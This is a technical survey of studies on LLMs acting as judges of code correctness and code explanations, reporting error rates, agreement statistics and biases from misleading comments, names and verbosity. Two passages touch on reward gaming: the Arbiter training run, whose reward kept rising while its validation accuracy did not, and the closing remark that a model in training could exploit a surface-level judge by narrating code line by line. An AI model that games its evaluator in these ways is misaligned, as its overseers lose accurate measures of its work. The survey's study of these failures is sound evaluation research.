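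Models from 2026 also differ greatly in how readily they reject. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared them as reviewers. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 94.8% of the wrong items and rejected 1.6% of the correct ones, while GPT-6 Astra accepted 40.4% of the wrong items and rejected 58.4% of the correct ones. A test with only wrong items would favor Astra, with a detection rate of 59.6% against 5.2% for Opus 4.8, but their J values were 0.01 and 0.03 respectively, both close to chance. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest J of the ten models listed, at 0.15. These results are not estimates for short mutated functions, where much older models did far better in Jin and Chen's test.

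### Whether step-by-step reasoning helps

Jin and Chen's results show that asking a judge for a justification and a fix makes it more likely to reject. They don't show that reasoning makes a judge worse. The longer prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation could not have affected the verdict.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025), used a prompt that told the model to describe what the program should do, then what the code actually does, and then compare the two before giving a verdict. On HumanEval, GPT-4o accepted 85.4% of correct programs with this prompt, up from 52.4% when it gave only a verdict. Across three models and three benchmarks, acceptance rose in seven of the nine comparisons, stayed the same in one and fell in one. However, the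 experiment included no buggy programs, the opposite flaw to Li and Shin's, so a judge that accepted everything would have scored 100%.

Pairwise comparisons avoid both flaws. If a judge has to say which of two programs is correct, being generally lenient or strict doesn't help it. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) used pairs of good and bad responses to coding tasks, and models that reason at length before answering consistently did better than the others. Some models without such reasoning, including Claude 3.5, scored below 60%, when guessing would score 50%. These models also differ in other ways, but *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of reasoning by running small Qwen 3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. The models were more accurate with it on, and adding examples or marking criteria to the prompt didn't make up for turning it off.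 But the tasks also covered chat and safety, so the result isn't specific to judging code.

Together these results suggest that reasoning before the verdict improves a judge's ability to tell correct code from incorrect code. This makes sense because catching a subtle mutant often means finding an input on which the description fails. Models still miss such inputs. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026), 14 models judged whether programs satisfied formal properties, such as always terminating. In 44% of the 1,069 missed violations that the study could classify, the model had analysed the code but overlooked the inputs or paths that caused the violation. Claude Opus 4.7 did the classifying, so the percentage depends on a model's judgement.

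### Recent models on harder programs

HumanEval's functions are short and have been public for years, so newer models may recognise the correct solutions and notice any departure from them. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) used 39 newer and harder problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad. They collected 900 programs written by people and language models, with two incorrect programs for every correct one. Models judged each program from the problem statement and the code. They also judged 1,525 programs from another source, all faulty.

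The small model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rejected 87.6% of the harder programs in the all-faulty set, slightly above GPT-4's detection rate in Li and Shin's experiment. Its accuracy on the harder Olympiad problems was 64.6%, slightly lower than if it had rejected every program. If it rejected faulty programs at the same rate in both sets, it accepted only about a fifth of the correct Olympiad programs, and its J was about 0.06.

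Larger models did much better. Claude Opus 4.8 was right about 94.8% of the easier Olympiad programs and 82.4% of the harder ones. J can't be calculated exactly from accuracy, but the ratio of correct to incorrect programs sets limits on it. If a judge accepts a share *a* of correct programs and a share *b* of incorrect ones, its accuracy here is

A = (a + 2(1 − b)) / 3

For a given accuracy A of at least two-thirds, J is lowest, at 3A − 2, when all the errors are false rejections (b = 0), and highest, at (3A − 1)/2, when all of them are false acceptances (a = 1). For Opus 4.8, J is therefore between 0.84 and 0.92 on the easier programs and between 0.47 and 0.74 on the harder ones.

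Deng and colleagues also trained a judge, called Arbiter, which can run code before giving a verdict. In an early attempt, they rewarded it only for correct verdicts, and 85% of the programs in its training set were incorrect. Arbiter nearly stopped running code, and although its reward kept rising, its accuracy on separate validation problems stayed between 56% and 58%. For the final version, they gave most of the reward for a rejection only if Arbiter also produced an input that made the program fail. This version accepted 77% of the correct programs and about 11% of the incorrect ones on the harder Olympiad problems, for a J of about 0.66. With an extra penalty for false acceptances, Arbiter accepted only about 7% of the incorrect programs, but it also accepted only 63% of the correct ones, and its J fell to about 0.55.

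## LLM judges checked against tests and human ratings

Researchers can check an LLM judge's verdict on code by running tests. Most check a judge of explanations, which the literature usually calls summaries, by comparing its ratings with people's. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) uses both methods. Its judges are old now, but the study shows how the same model performs on both tasks.

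### Verdicts on code

Eight models judged whether 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions did what their descriptions required. The problems came from CoderEval, which is more complex than HumanEval and includes functions that depend on outside code. Human developers wrote one solution to each problem, and the eight models wrote the rest. A solution counted as correct if it passed the benchmark's tests. Crupi and colleagues first removed problems with unreliable tests, including 26 Java problems whose tests accepted a function that was empty or only returned a fixed value.

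GPT-4-turbo was the best judge, and DeepSeek Coder 1.3B was among the worst:

| Judge | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, Java | 50% | 28% | 0.22 |
| GPT-4-turbo, Python | 35% | 54% | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, Java | 79% | 18% | 0.03 |

Crupi and colleagues also calculated Cohen's kappa between each judge and the tests, which reflects accuracy because one of the two raters is a test suite. GPT-4-turbo reached 0.21 on Java and 0.10 on Python. GPT-3.5-turbo (0.16) and DeepSeek Coder 33B (0.15) came closest on Java, and none of the other five exceeded 0.10. Some smaller models often gave no verdict, as DeepSeek Coder 6.7B did for 22% of the Python functions.

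These figures come from a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict. GPT-4-turbo did slightly worse when it gave only a verdict, with a kappa of 0.16 on Java and 0.05 on Python.

In a hand-checked sample of false acceptances, the judge had missed wrong behaviour in 37% of cases. In another 32% it lacked information about other code that a correct solution had to use, and in 27% the description was ambiguous. Anyone who saw only the description and the function would face those last two problems. Among false rejections, the most common cause (33%) was hallucination, where the judge objected to statements that weren't in the code or reported a feature as missing when it was there.

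In a smaller experiment, Crupi and colleagues took 332 correct functions that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had accepted. They made one random mutant of each function and one rewrite that kept its behaviour, for example by turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. A perfect judge would reject the mutant and accept the rewrite.

| Judge | Rewrites accepted | Mutants rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
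| GPT-4-turbo, Java | 79% | at least 88% | at least 0.67 |
| GPT-4-turbo, Python | 64% | 97% | 0.61 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, Java | 54% | at least 88% | at least 0.42 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, Python | 46% | at least 88% | at least 0.34 |

These values are much higher than the 0.22 and 0.11 above. A random mutation often breaks code in obvious ways, while a model's mistakes tend to look plausible. The experiment also left out every function that either judge had wrongly rejected. Computing an explanation's mutation score involves a similar filter on the original program, so the higher values are probably the better guide to how well GPT-4-turbo would judge whether an explanation is true of a mutated program.

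GPT-4-turbo was weakest on the rewrites, which left the program's behaviour unchanged. It reversed its verdict on 21% of them in Java and 36% in Python. A judge faces much the same situation when an explanation doesn't mention the changed detail, because the code looks different but the explanation is still true. A judge with these error rates would often give such an explanation a point it hadn't earned. Some of the reversals may be ordinary inconsistency, since a judge can answer differently when asked twice about the same program. Others may be reactions to surface features such as variable names, which the next section covers.

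### Whether judges favour their own work

The model that writes an explanation may also judge it. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) defines self-preference bias as the tendency of LLMs to favour their own responses when they act as judges. Crupi and colleagues looked for this bias by subtracting the share of solutions that passed the tests from the share that a judge accepted.

GPT-4-turbo accepted too much of every model's Java code, by 41 percentage points for its own code and by 19 to 35 points for the other models' code. The difference was statistically significant, but Crupi and colleagues classed the effect as negligible. Other judges also overrated GPT-4-turbo's code, including CodeLlama 34B, which overrated it by 42 points. None of the other useful judges favoured its own code.

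GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the human-written Java methods, all of which passed the tests, compared with 28% of correct Java methods overall. GPT-3.5-turbo rejected 72% of the human-written methods. Crupi and colleagues suggest that this is because human code looks less natural to a language model. Problem difficulty could also explain part of the gap, because the correct model-written methods come only from problems the models could solve, while the human-written methods cover every problem.

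### Ratings of summaries

For the second part, Crupi and colleagues collected 1,163 summaries of 198 long functions. The functions' developers wrote some of the summaries, and five models (three versions of CodeLlama, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo) wrote the rest. Nine people, three to each summary, rated them from 1 to 5 on content adequacy, conciseness, and fluency and understandability. The five models then rated the same summaries, and the researchers compared the models' ratings with the median human rating.

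They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same summary, and D_e is the average disagreement between ratings picked at random from the whole set. For numerical ratings, disagreement is usually the squared difference, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 4 against a 5. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. Unlike a correlation, alpha also falls if one rater consistently scores higher than another.

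| Quality (Java / Python) | People with each other | GPT-4-turbo with people | GPT-3.5-turbo with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content adequacy | 0.81 / 0.69 | 0.58 / 0.63 | 0.18 / 0.17 |
| Conciseness | 0.58 / 0.57 | 0.40 / 0.36 | −0.23 / −0.37 |
| Fluency and understandability | 0.62 / 0.56 | 0.29 / 0.44 | 0.41 / 0.25 |

GPT-4-turbo's ratings came closest to human ratings on content adequacy, where people also agreed most with each other. The CodeLlama models' ratings showed almost no agreement with human ratings, and two of the models gave nearly every summary a 4 for content adequacy.

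The study found no self-preference in GPT-4-turbo's ratings, but its content ratings could not have shown much. People gave its Java summaries an average of 4.68 out of 5 for content, so GPT-4-turbo could have overrated them by at most 0.32, and it overrated them by 0.13. It overrated CodeLlama 7B's summaries the most, giving them an average of 3.51, while people gave them 2.88, their lowest average for any model.

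Crupi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4-turbo is a reliable judge of summary quality, although it often fails on code correctness.

### A summary that people scored 2.75 and GPT-4o scored 5

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, got a much worse result for summaries. They took 50 pieces of code and had three models, picked at random from a pool of 12, summarise each one. Two people rated each of the 150 summaries for readability and consistency with the code, then gave it an overall score from 1 to 5. Wang and colleagues calculated the Pearson correlation between these overall scores and those of several automatic methods. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall exactly in line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

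| Scores compared with people's | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|
| The other human rater | 0.74 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.47 |
| G-Eval (20 scores from GPT-4o, averaged) | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o, one score | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | −0.17 |

ROUGE-L only measures the length of the longest word sequence a summary shares with a reference summary, yet it agreed with people better than any LLM judge did. The best LLM method reached 0.81 when judging code translated from one programming language to another, so the problem was specific to summaries. Comparing summaries in pairs didn't help. Asked to choose the better of two summaries or declare a tie, GPT-4o matched the human result 25% of the time, less than the 33% expected from guessing. When the two summaries swapped places, it gave the same answer only 16% of the time.

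Wang and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-4o rated a code summary much higher than people did. A model had summarised a method that goes through the files in a directory. The summary named the method's classes, described each step, and mentioned how the method logs errors and when it prints a count of files. People scored it 2.75 because the task was to state the core function briefly. GPT-4o scored it 5 and praised it for leaving nothing out. Wang and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's high score to verbosity bias, a tendency to prefer longer answers.

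However, nothing in Wang and colleagues' account suggests that the long summary was false. It might do very well on a mutation score, because a mutant that skips the error log or miscounts the files would contradict it. Neither mutant would contradict their one-sentence alternative, which says the method "filters out non-directory files". If the long summary is right, the alternative is also misleading, since "filters out" normally means "removes" and the method keeps those files for processing.

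The two studies probably disagree because they asked people to reward different things. Crupi and colleagues had people rate conciseness on its own scale, so wordiness counted against that score. Wang and colleagues used a single overall score, so a complete and accurate summary could lose points for length.

### Why agreement on quality doesn't establish accuracy on truth

Papers sometimes cite agreement with human ratings as evidence that a judge can detect factual conflicts. For example, *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (2026) uses a judge to list the contradictions between two summaries, and justifies this by citing strong correlations between LLM judges and people on code tasks.

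One trouble with this inference is that the ratings mostly don't measure truth. Conciseness and fluency are unrelated to it, and content adequacy is only partly related. The judges' prompt defined content adequacy as the extent to which a comment summarises all the information that a reader could infer from the code, which is mainly a measure of coverage. A true comment such as "Returns an element of the heap" would score badly on it.

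The other problem is that agreement across a varied set of summaries depends mostly on telling good ones from bad ones. Suppose four summaries differ in coverage and readability, and each is true of its original program but false of one mutant. People rate each summary one point lower for the mutant, because one detail is now wrong and the rest still fits. A judge that never notices the mutation can still agree closely with these ratings across the whole set.

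| Explanation | People, original | People, mutant | Judge, original | Judge, mutant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The judge's rating differs from the human rating by one point in four of the eight cases, so the average squared difference is 0.5. The average squared difference between two ratings picked at random from the table is about 3.07. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.5/3.07, or 0.84, which is higher than any figure in the study by Crupi and colleagues, including those for agreement between people. The Pearson correlation is 0.91. But the judge gives each explanation the same rating on the original and the mutant, so its J is 0 at any cutoff between "true" and "false".

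ROUGE-L is a real example of this. It agreed best with human ratings in the study by Wang and colleagues, but like the word-based grader of student descriptions, it doesn't use the code. GPT-4-turbo's results are consistent with this. On Python, its alpha was 0.63 for content adequacy, while its J was 0.11 for code correctness.

LLM judges' scores can correlate positively with human ratings and still be far off for whole groups of summaries. In *Agent4cs* (2026), people gave GPT-5's summaries an average of 3.72 and those of a small model, Qwen3-8B, 1.92. The LLM judges rated the two models nearly the same, with averages of 3.92 to 4.00 for GPT-5 and 3.74 to 3.98 for Qwen3-8B. The paper still reports a positive correlation between the LLM judges and people, and concludes that the judges approximate human judgement reasonably well.

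### Checking one claim at a time

A judge might do better if it checked each claim in an explanation separately. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) argues that judging a whole text at once dilutes the signal from an isolated mistake, because the text around it is correct. A mutation usually makes only one claim in an explanation false, so the mistake is likewise surrounded by correct claims.

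Bae, Na and colleagues (2026), in *ReFEree*, applied the idea to code summaries. Their method splits a summary into sentences and looks up related code elsewhere in the project. GPT-4.1-mini then answers four questions about each sentence:

- Does it give a wrong name for something in the code?
- Does it give a wrong type, such as a list where the code returns text?
- Does it misdescribe what the code does?
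- Does it include irrelevant or unsupported material?

Each answer counts as 1 for no problem and 0 for a problem, and the summary's score is the average. In one example, a summary said that a function calls `urlparse` and returns a list of parts of a web address, but the function actually calls `urlsplit` and returns a complete address. The method flagged both sentences of the summary and gave it 0.55, close to the human rating of 0.60 on the same scale.

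To test the method, Bae and colleagues had ChatGPT write summaries of 2,055 functions, each with at least one planted error. People rated the summaries' factual consistency from 1 to 5. Factual consistency is closer to truth than overall quality is, but the labels aren't fully independent of LLMs because three models proposed each label before people reviewed it. The table gives the average of three correlation coefficients for each method.

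| Method | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.037 | 0.172 |
| FActScore (splits the summary into small facts) | 0.391 | 0.355 |
| G-Eval (rates the whole summary) | 0.400 | 0.406 |
| G-Eval with related code | 0.418 | 0.463 |
| ReFEree without related code | 0.404 | 0.438 |
| ReFEree with related code | 0.459 | 0.480 |

ROUGE-L did far worse here than in the study by Wang and colleagues. The summaries also differed, but one would expect a drop when people rate factual accuracy instead of overall quality.

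The benefit of checking sentences separately looks small. Bae and colleagues report that ReFEree, which does this, improves on G-Eval by 15–18%, but part of that comes from giving ReFEree the related code. When both methods had that code, the gap was 0.041 on Python and 0.017 on Java. FActScore also splits summaries up, and it did no better than G-Eval. Separate checks made the scores more stable, however. When the researchers reworded the prompt, agreement between repeated scores on Java was 0.73 for ReFEree and 0.40 for G-Eval.

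On individual sentences, the method answered the four questions correctly about 93% of the time. How good that is depends on how often each answer is the correct one. A five-sentence summary with one error of one type gives 20 answers, 19 of which should be "no problem", so a judge that always answered "no problem" would be right 95% of the time on that summary.

Two parts of the method would also need to change before it could be used to judge whether explanations are true of mutants. The question about irrelevant material covers statements that aren't false, such as a remark that a function is useful in web crawlers. The averaging is a bigger problem, because if a mutation makes one of five sentences misdescribe the code, the score falls only from 1.00 to 0.95, although the explanation as a whole is now false.

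*Factored Verification* (2023), an early method for checking summaries of academic papers, has a model estimate the probability that each claim is correct. It then multiplies these estimates, rather than averaging them, to get the probability that the whole summary is correct. If nine claims have a probability of 0.99 and a tenth has 0.05, the average is 0.90 but the product is about 0.05. Multiplying suits mutants better because one doubtful claim is enough to lower the whole score, but it again penalizes long explanations.

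*Decomposed Entailment* has its model extract claims by copying them word for word, because a model that paraphrases may silently correct a mistake. With mutants, it would be safest to extract an explanation's claims once, before the judge sees any code, and use the same list for the original program and every mutant.

GPT-4.1-mini is a small model from 2025, and no published study appears to have measured how often a leading 2026 model accepts false explanations of code and rejects true ones. LLM judging is inexpensive. ReFEree costs about $0.004 per summary, so judging 100 explanations, each against its original program and 20 mutants, would cost about $8.40. One human rater would cost roughly $4,450 for the mutants alone.

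## How comments, names and wording sway an LLM judge

Comments and variable names don't change what a program does, so they shouldn't change a judge's verdict. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) changed the appearance of programs without changing their behaviour, and some acceptance rates moved by more than 20 percentage points. A mutant behaves differently from the original program but looks almost the same, so a judge that goes by appearance will do badly on mutants.

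### Six alterations that leave behaviour unchanged

Moon and colleagues used programs that people had submitted to beginner-level programming contests. In each of C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go, they took one correct and one incorrect program for each of 200 problems and removed all the comments. Six models reasoned step by step, then judged every program against its problem description. The researchers then altered the programs in one of six ways and had the models judge them again.

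| Alteration | What it involves | Average change (points) | Usual direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of correctness | a comment reading "correct code" | 16 | accept |
| Expert author | a comment crediting the code to an expert | 2 | weak, varies by model |
| Novice author | a comment crediting the code to a beginner | 5.6 | reject |
| Misleading description | two or three comments that misdescribe the code | 15.3 | reject |
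| Random names | 24 random letters in place of each variable name | 4.3 | accept |
| Unused code | an extra function that the program never calls | 3.1 | none |

The averages cover all the judges, all five languages, and both correct and incorrect programs. The first two averages are calculated from the paper's detailed results. The effects were about the same size in each language.

These are GPT-4o's results on Python:

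| Version | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comments, original names | 84.7% | 36.9% | 0.48 |
| Claim of correctness | 92.2% | 49.0% | 0.43 |
| Expert author | 84.6% | 39.2% | 0.45 |
| Novice author | 79.6% | 29.0% | 0.51 |
| Misleading description | 60.5% | 17.5% | 0.43 |
| Random names | 87.3% | 44.6% | 0.43 |
| Unused code | 77.7% | 32.8% | 0.45 |

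How often GPT-4o accepted programs changed a great deal, but its ability to tell correct programs from incorrect ones changed much less. Jin and Chen found a similar effect when they asked judges for explanations and fixes, which mostly made the judges stricter. Misleading descriptions did more damage in other cases, such as on Java, where they cut Gemini 2.0 Flash's J from 0.54 to 0.35.

J stays this high only if every program has the same alteration. If only the incorrect Python programs carried a claim of correctness, GPT-4o would accept 84.7% of the correct programs and 49.0% of the incorrect ones, for a J of 0.36. If the correct programs also had misleading comments, J would fall to about 0.12.

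The judges' written reasoning gives some idea of how this happens. In one of the paper's examples, the researchers added a false description to a correct program that calculates how long a group needs to travel through six cities when each vehicle has limited room. The judge repeated the description as a reason to reject the program. In the examples with a claim that the program was correct or written by an expert, the judge reasoned soundly about an incorrect program but still accepted it.

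Moon and colleagues also varied the strength of two alterations, with Gemini 2.0 Flash judging Python programs. Random one-letter names made the judge stricter, but names of two or more letters made it more lenient, increasingly so as the names got longer. Adding eight unused functions raised its acceptance of incorrect programs from 36.5% to 53.4%. The added functions also made the programs more than five times as long, so the judge may have been responding to program length alone.

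Wording outside the code can also sway a judge. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) had models choose the better of two candidates and added cues to the prompt without changing the candidates. Accuracy rose when a cue favoured the right answer and fell when it favoured the wrong one. A distraction in the prompt cut a GPT-based judge's accuracy at comparing software tests from 77.5% to 62.5%, the largest change for that judge. A prompt for calculating mutation scores therefore shouldn't reveal which program is the mutant.

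### Whether larger and newer models resist

Moon and colleagues conclude that a judge's size doesn't protect it from being misled. Misleading descriptions moved results by an average of 20.8 points for GPT-4o, 16.1 for GPT-4o-mini, 19.1 for Llama 3.1 70B and 11.7 for Llama 3.1 8B. But the smaller models' results started lower, so they could fall less. Llama 3.1 8B accepted only 12% of correct Python programs without misleading comments and 2% with them. On claims of correctness, the 8B model did slightly worse than the 70B model, and GPT-4o did much better than either.

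*CodeCrash* (2025) found more benefit from scale. It tested 17 models on code with altered structure and misleading text. Larger and newer models were less affected, and step-by-step reasoning also reduced the damage, but none of these removed it entirely. The three models trained to reason at length were the most robust, although plausible false cues sometimes led them into long, unproductive reasoning.

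The judges in Moon and colleagues' experiment date from early 2025 or before, so its percentages are a poor guide to leading models in 2026. The experiment still shows which biases to test for, and testing only on unaltered programs would miss them.

### One changed character

Khatib and colleagues mutated a hash map, a data structure that needs more space when too many of its slots are full. This is a simplified version of the change:

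```python
# original
def needs_resize(self):
    load_factor = self.size / self.capacity
    return load_factor > 0.7

# mutant: only the operator differs
    load_factor = self.size * self.capacity
```

The explanation "Returns whether the load factor, size divided by capacity, exceeds 0.7" is true of the original and false of the mutant. With three items in ten slots, the original calculates 0.3 and returns `False`, while the mutant calculates 30 and returns `True`.

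A judge could rely entirely on surface similarity, the overlap in words, names or style between an explanation and the code. It might count how many of the explanation's 11 words appear in the program, treating "returns" as "return" and splitting `load_factor` in two. It would find the same six in the original and the mutant: "returns", "load", "factor", "size", "capacity" and "0.7". The mutation makes "divided" wrong, but that word isn't in either program because both use symbols for arithmetic.

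At any cutoff, this judge gives an explanation the same verdict for both programs. It accepts true and false explanations at the same rate, so its J is 0. Every explanation it accepts for the original program gets a mutation score of zero, however accurate or vague.

The same judge could do well on an ordinary benchmark, as ROUGE-L did in Wang and colleagues' study, because a bad explanation there often describes something else entirely. "Sorts customers by name" has almost no words in common with `needs_resize`. (Similarity metrics did badly on real comments, as the next section describes.)

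An LLM judge is unlikely to rely on overlap every time. Suppose it does so for a share *w* of its verdicts, equally often for true and false explanations, and reads the code properly for the rest. If its J when reading properly is J_r, the overlap verdicts cancel out and leave

J = (1 − w) × J_r

If a judge has a J of 0.8 when it reads the code properly but relies on overlap half the time, its overall J is 0.4. The real loss could be larger or smaller, because a judge may rely on overlap mainly when the code is hard to follow.

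### Accepting a stale explanation

One error to expect is a false acceptance, in which the judge accepts the original program's explanation for the mutant because the names still fit. GPT-4 was misled by names in this way when it summarized a mutant of Khatib and colleagues' hash map, and it still described the load factor as "size divided by capacity". A judge that misread the code the same way would accept the old explanation.

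*EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar failure when models compared two programs. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly recognised that two programs for a graphics processor, which runs many threads at once, were equivalent. The researchers then made two faulty versions of one program, each by deleting a line that makes the threads wait for one another. If either line is missing, threads can read or overwrite shared data too early. o3-mini still called each faulty version equivalent to the other program.

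Surface changes can also make a model miss a mutation. In *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025) planted faults such as swapped operators in more than 1,300 Python and Java programs and asked ten models to find the faulty line. When a model succeeded, they altered the program without changing its behaviour and asked again. The models failed on 78% of these second attempts. They still found 29% of the faults with misleading variable names, 26% with misleading comments and 20% with added dead code, which has no effect on the result.

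Some of those failures may be ordinary inconsistency, and naming the exact line is harder than giving a yes-or-no verdict. Still, the faults resembled ordinary mutants, and the newer Claude and Gemini versions improved on their predecessors by only 1–2%. Position also mattered. Of the faults that models found, 56% were in the first quarter of the program and 6% were in the last quarter.

### Rejecting a true explanation

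The opposite error is a false rejection, in which the judge rejects a true explanation because the mutant's text no longer matches its wording. Equivalent mutants invite this error. Consider a loop that adds up the first `n` prices in a list, where `n` is between 0 and the length of the list:

```python
i, total = 0, 0
while i < n:        # equivalent mutant: while i != n
    total += prices[i]
    i += 1
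return total
```

An explanation might say that the loop "stops when `i` is no longer less than `n`". This is true of both the original and the mutant, because `i` starts at 0 and rises by 1 until it reaches `n`. But the mutant contains `!=`, so a judge that matches phrases to symbols will treat "less than" as an error.

To avoid the mistake, a judge has to connect the condition with the lines that set and increase `i`. Shu and colleagues found that models deciding whether mutants were equivalent often treated statements in isolation and missed guarantees from elsewhere in the method. In 19 of the errors the researchers examined, the model missed an equivalence that depended on algebra or arithmetic.

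Models also tend to judge that programs behave differently when their code looks different. In Li and colleagues' graphics-processor programs, o3-mini correctly classified 90.5% of the non-equivalent pairs but only 27.5% of the equivalent ones. The equivalent pairs had heavily restructured code, and the non-equivalent pairs came from different programs, so classifying pairs as non-equivalent whenever they look different would produce much the same pattern. Yet the same model missed the deleted lines described above. A similar tendency could explain GPT-4-turbo's reversals on harmless rewrites in Crupi and colleagues' study.

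### Why restating the code could pay

This second error could favour explanations that restate code line by line. Here are two true explanations of the loop:

- **Purpose:** "Returns the total of the first `n` prices."
- **Restatement:** "Sets `i` and `total` to 0. While `i` is less than `n`, adds `prices[i]` to `total` and 1 to `i`. Returns `total`."

Suppose a judge rejects an explanation only when a phrase in it visibly conflicts with a line of code. The table compares this judge with a perfect judge on three mutants.

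| Mutant | Purpose, perfect | Restatement, perfect | Purpose, surface judge | Restatement, surface judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `i < n` to `i != n` (equivalent) | true | true | true | false |
| `total += prices[i]` to `total -= prices[i]` | false | false | true | false |
| `i` starts at 1 instead of 0 | false | false | true | false |
| Mutation score | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0/3 | 3/3 |

Both explanations deserve two points, but the surface judge gives the purpose statement none and the restatement full marks. The restatement's point for the equivalent mutant is unearned. It deserves the other two points, because each of those mutants directly contradicts one of its phrases. To give the purpose statement the same two points, the judge would have to work out that the loop no longer returns the right total.

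This argument relies on a hypothetical judge, and no study seems to have tested it on explanations of mutants. The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues' study, in which GPT-4o rated a step-by-step summary far higher than people did, but a general preference for longer answers would explain that equally well. If the effect is real, it is a systematic error, and a model in training could learn to exploit it by narrating code.

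### Removing comments

Removing comments is the easiest remedy, since a program can do it automatically. It completely undoes the four of Moon and colleagues' six alterations that consist only of comments. For GPT-4o on Python, removing misleading descriptions would raise acceptance of correct programs from 60.5% back to 84.7%, and J from 0.43 to 0.48.

Removing comments could help more on mutants. The misleading comments used by Moon and colleagues contradicted the problem description, which pushed judges towards rejection. A comment left over from the original program usually agrees with the original's explanation, so it would probably push a judge towards wrongly accepting that explanation for a mutant. Python docstrings, which describe a function at its start, need removing for the same reason.

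Many errors would remain, since GPT-4o accepted 36.9% of the incorrect Python programs even when they had no comments. Printed text also has to stay because it is part of the program's behaviour, so the label "Wallet: " that seems to have misled GPT-4 in Khatib and colleagues' experiment would remain.

### Renaming variables

There is little good evidence that replacing names with meaningless ones helps an LLM judge, though it does reduce surface similarity. Random names made GPT-4o more likely to accept incorrect Python programs and lowered its J from 0.48 to 0.43. On C++, they lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's J from 0.45 to 0.36.

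In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) removed meaningful names from programs and asked models to predict the output, which doesn't depend on names. The share of correct first answers fell from 85.7% to 76.1% on one benchmark and from 85.4% to 71.2% on another. GPT-4o's scores for summarising whole classes also fell, from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, although another copy of GPT-4o did the scoring. The model summarising the code recognised a Minesweeper game when it had the original names, but described updates to a grid line by line when they were removed.

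The loss was small for contest programs, which mostly use short, generic names anyway. GPT-4o's summary scores there fell from 73.4 to 70.1.

Renaming `size` to `var1` in the code can also make an explanation that mentions size seem false, unless the explanation is changed to match. And since the original and the mutant would share the new names, a judge that relied only on overlap between code and explanation would still give both the same verdict. Renaming can help only if it makes the judge read the operators more carefully, but the results on predicting output suggest that models are worse at following renamed code.

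### Showing the difference between the programs

A judge could instead see the explanation with both versions of the program, or with the changed lines. Research on outdated comments often works this way. *CCISolver*, for example, defines the task as deciding whether a code change has made an existing comment inconsistent with the code. This assumes that the comment was true before the change. For mutation scores, the judge would first have to accept the explanation as true of the original program, without seeing the mutant.

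*Larger Is Not Always Better* (Nguyen, Bui and Nguyen, 2025) describes a small model trained for this task. The researchers marked each piece of code as added, deleted, replaced or kept, and listed the old and new code separately. On a standard set of Java comments, the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 90.9%, against 86.2% for *CCISolver*. But *CCISolver* is also given the change, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit of including it. Training required about 33,000 labelled examples, though the method ran on a modest graphics card.

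Predicting which files in a software project have defects raises a related problem. In *From Illusion to Insight*, Hesamolhokama, Rohani and colleagues (2025) point out that most files keep the same label from one version to the next, so a model can seem accurate by repeating the old answer. An overlap judge does the same when it gives a mutant the same verdict as the original program. The researchers gave models the code changes and had several copies debate them. They report that this made the models significantly better at catching new defects, though the debate may account for some of the improvement.

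The most direct evidence from an unmodified LLM comes from Li and colleagues, who tested o3-mini on two pairs of programs that differed by deleted waiting instructions. After they told it that these instructions were gone, it correctly called both pairs non-equivalent and explained why. This is promising, but there were only two cases, and the hint may have given away the answer.

A judge shown the difference between the original and mutated programs may reject a true explanation just because something changed. A fair test would include many changes that leave the explanation true, and would report false rejections as well as false acceptances. Showing both programs in full would roughly double the code in each prompt, though showing only the changed lines would add less.

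## Tests written from the explanation: document testing

Comments can sway an LLM judge, but they don't change what a program returns. Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024) relied on this fact to check comments in *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*. They had a language model write tests from a comment, ran the tests on the method the comment describes, and took failures as evidence that the comment was false. They called this document testing. Newer models have replaced theirs, so the error rates are out of date, but later tools still follow much the same steps.

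### How often generated comments were false

Kang and colleagues first needed comments with known errors. They chose 180 public methods from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in open-source Java projects, and favoured methods with long human-written comments. StarCoder, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each wrote a comment for every method, 540 in all. The first author compared each generated comment with the human-written one, the method's code and any methods it called, and labelled the generated comment inaccurate if even one statement was false.

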